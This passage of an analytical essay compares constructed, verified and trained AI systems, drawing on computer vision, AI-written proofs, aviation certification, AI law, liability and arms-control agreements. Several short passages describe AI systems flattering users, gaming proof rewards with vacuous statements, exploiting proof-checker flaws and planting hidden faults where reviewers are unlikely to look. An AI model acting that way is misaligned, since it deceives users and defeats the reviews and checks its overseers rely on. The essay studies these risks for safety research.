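Benchmark scores provide little of that evidence. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* discusses the economist Joshua Gans's argument that users run into more errors than a model's average performance suggests, because of a statistical effect called the inspection paradox. If buses leave at alternating gaps of 5 and 15 minutes, the average gap is 10 minutes, but three-quarters of passengers who turn up at random arrive during a long gap, so the average gap they experience is 12.5 minutes. Similarly, users are more likely to land in the wide gaps in a model's abilities. Businesses therefore have to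 pay for human oversight and for testing on their own tasks, and a system that needed less of either could make up for some lost accuracy.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for a fully constructed system. If the plant can add the written rule to the trained sorter, it gets the better accuracy and the lower fire risk for $50,000. It would then choose the trained sorter after all, but still use the part of the constructed sorter that prevents fires.

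### Where the comparison with vision breaks down

The plant would pay for a lower risk of fire, but the vision contests gave no credit for assurance. HOG's guarantee about uniform changes in brightness, for example, did not raise its score on PASCAL VOC. Designed systems would have had a better chance in a market that rewards such proofs. This difference helps Guaranteed Safe AI most, because it aims to produce a proof or a numerical bound that a buyer can check. Constructability offers readable code, but the record of engineered vision suggests that readable parts make a system's behaviour only a little more predictable. Scientist AI has a bound, but nobody can compute the quantities in it.

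Vision researchers also compared complete systems that did the same job, while a safety check can be much simpler than the system it checks. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 is an answer takes one multiplication. Hubinger suggests looking for a similar shortcut with AI. It may be very hard to detect directly whether a network is deceiving people, but it could be easier to verify another property that rules deception out, such as the network choosing its answers by a fixed standard rather than by their consequences.

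This doesn't work for every property. Suppose a company in 2012 had used Tokyo's hand-engineered system to check AlexNet, and accepted a label only if it was among the Tokyo system's five guesses. Based on the two systems' contest results, the checker would have rejected somewhere between 12% and 26% of the correct labels, depending on how often both systems failed on the same photographs. A check that requires recognition has to be about as good at recognition as the system it checks. Hubinger adds that even a more capable overseer might fail to catch a deceptive network, because deception could be easier to hide than to detect.

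Simple checks therefore help Guaranteed Safe AI wherever people can state the property exactly, as with the water tank or a car's following distance, and they help ARIA's work on verified software for the same reason. They help LawZero's guardrail less. Its rule for blocking an action is simple, but the Predictor has to foresee the harm a very capable agent might cause, which could take nearly as much ability as the agent has. Constructability gains little from simple checks because it aims to build the whole system from readable parts, and the whole system has to compete.

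Finally, vision was easy to score. Every ImageNet photograph had an official label, so training could reduce almost exactly the error that the judges measured. Nobody has a comparable set of labelled examples of AI catastrophes. Developers instead reward something they can measure, such as users' approval, which may teach the system to flatter users. Learning's main strength is reducing a measured error, so that strength is a weaker guide to which approach will win on safety.

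Designers face the same difficulty, since they can't write a specification for harm they can't define. For now, this limits Guaranteed Safe AI to narrow properties. Constructability has an advantage here because a reviewer doesn't need a complete definition of danger to reject a function designed to fight humans. Scientist AI also has an advantage, because developers can score its predictions against data without first defining harm. They would still need a definition to ask the Predictor how likely an action is to cause harm, and they would have few real disasters to test its answers against.

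Companies can measure performance, such as how often a model writes working code, much more easily than safety. Competition will therefore tend to improve performance faster than safety, just as it drove up performance on ImageNet. A constructed system might be much safer than its rivals and still lose to them if buyers couldn't measure the difference.

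## Could AI programmers make constructed systems competitive?

The argument from computer vision depends on constructed systems improving only as fast as experts can work on them. That was true of HOG, but language models now write code and mathematical proofs in quantities no team of people could match. If a shortage of experts was the main obstacle for constructed systems, they should now be catching up. So far, the evidence that they are is much clearer for proofs about ordinary software than for programs that do what trained networks do.

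### The price of a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. For years the best-known example was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls every other program's access to memory and devices. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C code, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof took 200,000 hand-written lines, or about 27 for each line of code it covered. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. Verification alone took about 20, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

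The team proved that the code does exactly what its specification says. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the proof to the machine code and to the rules about which program may access what. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the total cost at about $3.5 million, or less than $400 per line, and says a similar kernel without proofs had cost a third to a half as much. That is a bearable alignment tax for a small program that many others depend on. At the same price per line, 100 million lines would cost about $40 billion.

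DARPA's HACMS programme showed that such proofs were useful outside the laboratory. One of its projects built the software for a military drone on seL4. If attackers take over the drone's camera program, for example, the kernel prevents them from reaching the flight controls. ARIA, whose incoming chief executive had led HACMS, hoped in 2025 that AI would make this kind of work faster and cheaper.

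### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times as many as seL4 needed. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

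The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into statements to prove. Each statement has roughly this form:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. An assertion is a condition a programmer has written into the code, such as "the image width is greater than zero".

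No amount of fuzzing could establish this. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes, and trying them all at a million per second would take 38 billion years. Proving it means reasoning about the code instead. Suppose a loop copies an input into a buffer with positions 0 to 99 and always stops before position 100. The position starts at 0 and rises by one each time, so it can't leave the buffer, however long the input is. If the loop also wrote to position 100, an input of 101 bytes would overwrite whatever came next in memory, and the proof would fail at that step. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

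The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with a mathematical model standing in for Linux. It doesn't cover faulty hardware or parts of a library that the tests never call. It also doesn't require the output to be correct, so an image library that always returned the wrong picture would satisfy the property, as would a program that quit immediately. Comparing the two projects by lines of proof therefore exaggerates the progress since seL4, whose proof covered everything the specification required of the kernel.

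Other work has already begun to ease some of those limits. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method follows the published standard, which means the proof covers whether the output is correct. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof covering everything a Linux process does when it runs one x86 program. Human experts guided the AI models in that project.

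### Specifications are the new bottleneck

Anthropic and Theorem could work at this scale partly because they didn't need a new specification for each library. The fuzz tests already existed, and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. Theorem's *lf-lean* generalises this idea by having people write and check one program that generates the specification for every task of a certain kind, so adding tasks doesn't add human checking. Theorem reports that this made verified translation between two proof languages 350 times faster than by hand.

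Language models are much less reliable when they have to work out what the specification should be. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially a textbook description of the general method, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The formal models that leading AI systems wrote scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

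A valid proof can also be worthless. In another of their examples, a model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An AI system that is rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to produce statements like this.

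Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, doubts that overall correctness can be specified for some software. A database has fairly exact rules, but a user interface is more like a car seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. Most of what people want from general AI is more like the user interface. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps ARIA's firewalls and other systems with exact requirements, but does little to solve the problem of defining harm.

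### Behaviour written as code

Proofs about a program are useful for constructed AI only if the program can do the job. Segerie and Gédéon cite two precedents, Eureka and Voyager, which date from 2023 and used OpenAI's GPT-4.

Eureka gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a task, such as making a robot hand spin a pen. GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward formulas, and Eureka trained a separate controller with each. Eureka then gave GPT-4 each controller's results, along with data on how the parts of its formula had behaved during training, and prompted it for improved versions of the best formula. GPT-4 replaced only the person who designs the reward, and its final formulas beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

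Voyager proposed a goal in Minecraft, such as making a pickaxe, wrote a function to achieve it, ran the function and used any error messages to correct it. Functions that worked went into a library, where later functions could call them. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. But it received the nearby blocks and creatures as data from the game, so it didn't need vision.

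More recent experiments compare model-written programs with trained networks on the same tasks. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve Python programs that play Atari video games. After each round of play, the model received written feedback and a record of what the program had done, then rewrote parts of the code. The table shows scores for the best programs and for DQN and PPO, two standard ways of training a network by reward.

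| Game | Program | Length of program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 131 lines | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Breakout | 353 | 125 lines | 302 | 443 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 146 lines | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 |

A program of 131 lines won Pong 21–0, which is a real success for readable code, given that a standard network for these games has about 1.7 million weights. The model that wrote it had a good deal of help from people, who wrote the starting code, decided which functions each program should have, and put strategy hints into the feedback. When the model received feedback only from short stretches of play, its best Pong score was 7. The programs took 36 to 91 minutes to develop and the networks took 2 to 27 hours, but Kuang and colleagues note that a highly optimised trainer can train a network to score about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes.

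Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, needed less human guidance and tested more games. Their programs beat PPO on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps. PPO won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The program for Pong needed only about 25,000 steps of play, and its decisive improvement is easy to follow. An early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to

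predicted height = current height + 5 × (change in height per step)

so for a ball at height 60 that moves 3 pixels per step, the paddle heads for 75. The model also made the paddle follow its target more closely. The score went from −8 to +18 in the next game.

The model assigns credit in a new way, by reading a record of the failure and working out which line to change. Vision researchers used to do the same, but the model can try 20 versions in one run. This method is less dependable than gradient descent. In 72% of the games, the current version scored lower than the best one so far, so the method only works because it keeps the best program.

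For simulated walking robots, the same group used a design much like HOG with a linear classifier. The language model writes a list of features, such as a joint's angle or a wave that repeats with each stride, and a random search fits the weights that turn those features into forces at the joints. The model writes several lists independently, and the program keeps the one that works best after fitting. On nine of ten tasks, these controllers beat a rival method that plans with a model-written simulation of the environment. But the features are as fixed as SIFT's once fitting begins, because the model doesn't revise them when the robot falls over.

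Readable structure did make the programs easy to adapt. Ahmed and colleagues developed programs to play Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and then changed the game's physics. The best programs still worked with stronger gravity and narrower gaps, without any changes. Some other changes to the game only required refitting the numbers in the code, but upward gravity required different logic.

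Other groups are extending the idea. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps a population of programs for multiplayer games and starts each new round from the three with the highest Elo scores. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that language models should write the world model as a program too, so that a verifier can check a robot's plans against it. In Delgrange's warehouse example, the world model wrongly predicts that a shortcut the robot has rarely used is free of forklifts. The verifier would have to track where the program has little evidence behind it and mark such routes as uncertified.

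None of these results shows that AI programmers could have saved hand-engineered vision. In both Atari studies, other software first converts each screen into a list of objects with their names, positions and speeds, so the program doesn't have to find the ball itself. Finding objects in images is the part of the problem on which designed systems lost in 2012. It is easy in Atari, where the ball always looks the same, but hard in photographs of Samoyeds. The constructability prototype did use photographs, and it needed trained networks even to find petals.

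### Turning networks into programs

Researchers can try to extract a program from a network that already works instead of writing one from scratch. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues studied the units that detect curves in a network trained on ImageNet. They found that a curve unit combines signals from earlier units that detect short lines, and responds when the angles of those lines change gradually along an arc. They tested this explanation by setting the weights of a replacement by hand, without any training, which produced working curve detectors.

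This is about as complete as an explanation of a learned feature can be, and it took a team of specialists a long time to cover one family of simple units. It also covered only the kind of feature that engineered systems started with, such as an edge or a curve, which people can define in terms of pixels, unlike a dog's face.

Automatic methods have worked on small networks with simple tasks. VIPER, a 2018 method that Kuang and colleagues cite as a forerunner, trains a decision tree to copy a network's choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball above the paddle?" VIPER gives most weight to situations where a wrong choice would have serious consequences. Its developers proved that its tree for a simplified version of Pong never loses. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues converted networks trained on tasks such as adding binary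 numbers into short Python programs, and succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. Those tasks are a good test of the method because people could already write programs for them, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how it would work on networks that do things nobody can program.

### Can anyone audit the result?

If AI programmers produced a complete constructed AI, people would still have to find out whether it was safe. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people already have gaps in their understanding of programs written by AI agents. A person can understand a short Pong program by reading it, but may not understand much larger software even if every line makes sense.

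In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude agents copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into the proof language Lean. The agents have written 613,318 lines, which cover 16% of CPython. If the rest is similar, the full description will have nearly four million lines, and a person reading 200 lines an hour would need almost ten working years to read it. CPython is a fairly conventional program that people wrote, and it doesn't do tasks like image recognition.

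Reviewers also miss things. The bugs Claude found in the 123 libraries had survived in public code, some for years, although nobody had tried to hide them. An AI system trying to hide a fault would put it where reviewers are least likely to look. If it planted 100 faults and reviewers had an independent 99% chance of catching each one, the probability of catching them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and one surviving fault might be enough.

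One defence is to restrict how the code may be written. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, forbids functions that call themselves in its C programs, and requires every loop that is meant to end to have an upper limit that a checking tool can confirm. Such rules remove many places where something could be hidden, but they make some programs longer or harder to write.

Another way to check code written by AI is to use more AI. Andrews and Zhang accept a function only after a second agent has checked it. That should catch many ordinary mistakes, but two agents based on similar models may overlook the same things. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models judging specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

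Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, however long they are. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. Anyone can read the theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, though hardly anyone will read the proof.

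This answer is convincing when the requirement is as short and clear as the theorem. People must still trust the checker and the definitions, and Keles reports that programmers now worry about AI exploiting a flaw in the checker. The answer is less convincing for constructability, which relies on reviewers to spot dangers that nobody has defined. If people could define those dangers, they could try to prove that a trained network avoids them and wouldn't need readable code.

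### The same labour improves networks

People who build learned systems can also use AI programmers. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that a Claude model optimised more than 30 trained networks for biology in just under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average.

Cheaper labour should nonetheless help constructed systems more than learned ones, because labour is a larger part of their cost. Suppose a constructed system and a learned one each cost $10 million to develop. Labour accounts for $9.5 million of the first and $2 million of the second, and computing power accounts for the rest. If AI makes labour 100 times cheaper, the constructed system costs about $0.6 million and the learned one about $8 million. If AI programmers also make the computing four times as efficient, the learned system still costs about $2 million, much more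 than the constructed one.

However, lower development costs only help a constructed system if it works well enough to use. For Pong or a compression library, a readable or verified program can already do everything required, and AI labour may well make it the normal choice. The obstacle to recognising objects in photographs was that people didn't know what program to write. Language models have been trained on text covering most of what people know about dogs, but it is still unclear whether they can turn that knowledge into a program that works on pixels. A developer with access to such a model can also give it the photograph directly instead of having it write a program.

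## Could law, liability, buyers or agreements favour constructed systems?

On an open market, a constructed system has to match a trained one or cost much less. But governments, courts and large buyers can change the requirements for selling a product. In commercial aviation, for example, regulators have long judged an aircraft's software partly by how its engineers wrote it.

### How aviation authorities approve software

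A software failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No affordable amount of test flying can demonstrate such a low rate, which is the same problem that led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to write their driving rules. Authorities therefore also ask for evidence from the development process. Most companies follow DO-178C, a standard completed in 2011 that both American and European authorities accept. It sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have:

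| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | serious or fatal injuries to some people on board | 69 | every decision, both ways |
| C | much more work for the crew, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | every statement in the code |
| D | inconvenience, such as a changed route | 26 | no set amount of code |

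The standard requires traceability, which means engineers must be able to trace each written requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and each line of code back to a requirement. Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and either the landing gear is unlocked or the flaps are not set. An inspector can ask to see the line that does this. A line that serves no requirement might do something nobody intended, so the engineers have to justify or remove it.

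Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough for the warning:

| Below 500 feet | Gear unlocked | Flaps not set | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The top two rows differ only in height, the first and third only in the gear, and the bottom two only in the flaps. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the top test would fail. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and over a thousand for a decision with ten conditions. This method can test ten conditions with as few as 11.

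### Why trained networks fit the standard badly

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that training breaks the link between requirements and code. A network may have thousands of weights, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves. The FAA concludes that existing software guidance is "not adequate" for such components.

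Coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give a neural network 100% coverage. The program that runs a network repeats the same few instructions for every unit (multiply, add, replace negative values with zero), so any input runs all of them. A network that mistakes every cow for a horse would therefore get the same score as one that never does.

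Code that people can read suits these rules much better, even if a language model wrote it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If engineers rely on the output without that check, they must qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. So a company could use an opaque model to write flight software and its proofs, provided independent checks covered everything the model produced. ARIA wants something similar for security software.

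### What the authorities accept in 2026

The FAA works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted a description of the network and the conditions it was meant for, details of its training data, and test results. The FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing regulations. The component is only level D. The network also replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computation, so engineers presumably had correct answers to compare it with, whereas no such algorithm exists for recognising a pedestrian.

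EASA began with general guidance. It initially accepts learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers train them on labelled data before installation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says safety-related systems may not keep learning in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft safety systems and air traffic control.

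Much of this is still provisional. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI rules, and that a second proposal would apply them to particular parts of aviation. The joint industry standard for machine learning was due in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, one of the bodies writing it, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The standard's first edition covers only levels C and D. In October 2025, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

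The newest collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, is nearly an exception. The FAA says that machine learning produced the risk models behind the system's advice to pilots. But ACAS X is more like Guaranteed Safe AI than like AlexNet, because engineers wrote down how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a program then calculated the best advice for each situation.

Certification has therefore kept constructed software in the most critical jobs, which safety concerns did not do in self-driving cars. But it has not revived hand-designed recognition. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the aviation industry wants machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. Where nobody can write the program and regulators won't accept a neural network, the pilot keeps doing the job. A similar rule for general AI would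 leave many tasks to people, at least for a while.

Traceable software can also be dangerous if its requirements are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and 346 people died after a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The program was conventional code and did what its requirements called for. Those requirements let it act on one sensor, which gave false readings, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it.

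### Do the new AI laws care how a system is built?

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and reach suitable accuracy and robustness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. None of these duties requires a proof or readable code, although readable code may make the documentation easier to write.

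The definition of AI does favour hand-written programs, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A hand-written program that sorts job applications could therefore avoid the high-risk duties, while a network doing the same job would have to meet them. But the exclusion probably wouldn't cover code written by a language model, which is what Segerie and Gédéon propose. Developers of a verified network would also have to meet the duties.

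The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer can comply with all three laws while releasing only trained networks. Audits could eventually favour systems with proofs, since an auditor can rerun a proof checker without trusting the developer, but the laws don't require developers to provide proofs.

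A legal duty can favour readable systems without mentioning them. An older American law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants specific reasons. A traditional scorecard makes this easy because it adds up points. If an applicant needs 600 points and has 540, having lost 50 for missed payments and 10 for a short credit history, the main reason is the missed payments. This is partly why scorecards have remained common in American lending. But the law doesn't require a readable model, and some lenders now use more complex learned models and run a separate program to estimate which factors mattered most.

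### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, so a safer design saves it money. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove negligence. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer with clear requirements, code and tests would find it easier to rebut that presumption. But readable code can also help the claimant find the faulty line.

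Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million, because it can lose at most $10 billion. If a safer design costs $50 million, the developer saves money by not using it, even though the design is worth far more than that to everyone else.

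Compulsory insurance can reduce this problem. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, and the insurers inspect the plants. The law also caps the industry's liability, because private companies would not otherwise have built reactors. A similar law for AI might also need a cap.

Insurers also need a way to estimate the risk. If an insurer believed the fire figures in the recycling plant example, it would charge much less to cover the constructed sorter than the trained one. An insurer that couldn't compare the sorters' risks would charge the same for both, and the plant would have no reason to choose the safer one.

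The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An executive at another insurer, Mosaic, told the paper that the output of large language models was too much of a black box to cover. Munich Re, however, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and bases its prices on tests of how often a model goes wrong. So insurers can rely on testing when errors are frequent enough to count. Evidence from how a system was constructed should be most useful for rare disasters, which are also the hardest to insure.

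### Buyers who asked for proof

A large buyer can require assurance without waiting for a law. Paris's transport authority did so for the driverless trains on Métro line 14, which opened in 1998. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how engineers wrote a mathematical specification of the safety-critical software, refined it step by step into code, and proved that each step preserved the required properties. This took almost 28,000 small proofs, most of them automatic. Later testing found no errors in the proved software. The authority could state its requirements exactly, for example that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, and could make suppliers meet them.

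In 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a broader rule, interim standard 00-55, which required contractors to use formal methods for safety-critical software. Many in the industry objected that formal methods were expensive and that too few engineers knew how to use them. In the mid-2000s the ministry moved to a standard that set safety goals and let contractors choose their evidence. AI-written proofs now weaken both objections, so a similar rule might last longer, but only for properties that the buyer can specify.

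Governments can also pay for research into safer designs before there is a product to buy. In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. With that money, the organisation doesn't have to beat commercial developers to survive. If its guardrail works, companies will still have to be willing, or obliged, to use it.

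### Why one developer's restraint is unstable

A developer could also choose the better-assured system voluntarily, but competition makes this costly. Suppose two companies share a $10 billion market equally if they release at the same time, and verification would delay a release by six months. If only one company delays, it loses $2 billion in sales to the other. The payoffs are:

| | Other company verifies | Other company doesn't |
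|---|---|---|
| Company verifies | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Company doesn't verify | $7 billion | $5 billion |

Each company earns $2 billion more by skipping verification, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it, although they would have earned the same $5 billion if both had verified. A penalty of more than $2 billion for skipping would make verifying more profitable, but a $1 million fine would not.

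Anthropic's policy on pausing shows this pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safety measures in place. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

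Critics see the change as evidence that such promises are unreliable. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web. Bengio objects more broadly that no company or country is prepared to build such AI safely. He acknowledges that shareholders and competition constrain AI companies, but rejects the argument that each must build it first because its rivals would be less responsible.

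Anthropic's argument gives good reason to doubt that one company pausing alone would achieve much. It is a weaker argument for continuing, because the case for continuing depends on whether a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals safer or mainly makes them hurry, and outsiders cannot measure either effect well. The critics are right about what was lost, because a promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when competitors are ahead, and a company that drops it under pressure gives competitors less reason to trust the next one.

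### What a binding agreement would have to verify

If every developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose customers by meeting it. Segerie and Gédéon think their plan would need an international agreement for this reason. The difficulty is that each party would gain by cheating, so the others would want evidence on several points:

- **Hidden training.** Inspectors would have to find large training runs that a developer had not declared. Big data centres are hard to hide, but more efficient methods would let developers train the same system with fewer chips.
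- **The system in use.** An inspector who approves a program has to know that the same program is running later. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, can reveal any change, provided that inspectors can read it on the machines themselves.
- **The property.** The parties would have to agree on a specification. A small program could then check the proof, even if the parties didn't trust one another.
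- **The method of construction.** A rule that allowed only "code" would be easy to evade, because a developer can write out a trained network as millions of lines of multiplication and addition. The rule would need a limit on numbers fitted by training, or a test of whether reviewers really understood the program.

This favours Guaranteed Safe AI over constructability, which would depend on reviewers' judgement, and rivals could dispute that.

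Arms control shows why inspection matters. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors visit bases and watch missiles being destroyed, and the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated nearly 2,700. The treaty still ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

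Bengio recalls the failed American plan to put atomic weapons under international control, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. Part of the disagreement was about order, since the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. An AI agreement would face a similar dispute if the leading developer had to slow down before anyone could confirm that the others had done so.

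### The case against favouring constructed systems

Rules that favour assurance can keep worse technology in use. For years, the cost of approval helped keep angle-of-attack indicators out of most small aircraft, until the FAA simplified the process in 2014. These instruments warn pilots that the wing is close to losing lift, a common cause of fatal accidents. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if American and European authorities each demand separate evidence, the cost could similarly stop manufacturers from using machine learning at all, including for finding casualties and detecting obstacles. EASA agrees that some AI applications could make flying safer in ways that conventional methods can't.

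A delay of this kind can increase total deaths even if the rule prevents some accidents. Suppose a learned warning system would save 20 lives a year but cause two deaths a year through its own errors. Holding it back for five years to remove those errors would prevent ten deaths but allow 100 others.

Rules about process may also reward paperwork. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has this concern about the draft industry standard, which it thinks focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. The FAA would rather see measurements of that network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Relying on such measurements would be fairer to trained systems, but it would also reduce the advantage that aviation's rules now give constructed ones.

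Strict rules could push development to countries without them. Aviation largely avoids this problem because aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, whereas anyone can download an AI model from abroad. A government has more control over the equipment an AI system needs to act. It could require a proved safety check on every DNA synthesiser or power-station controller in the country, wherever the AI sending the commands comes from.
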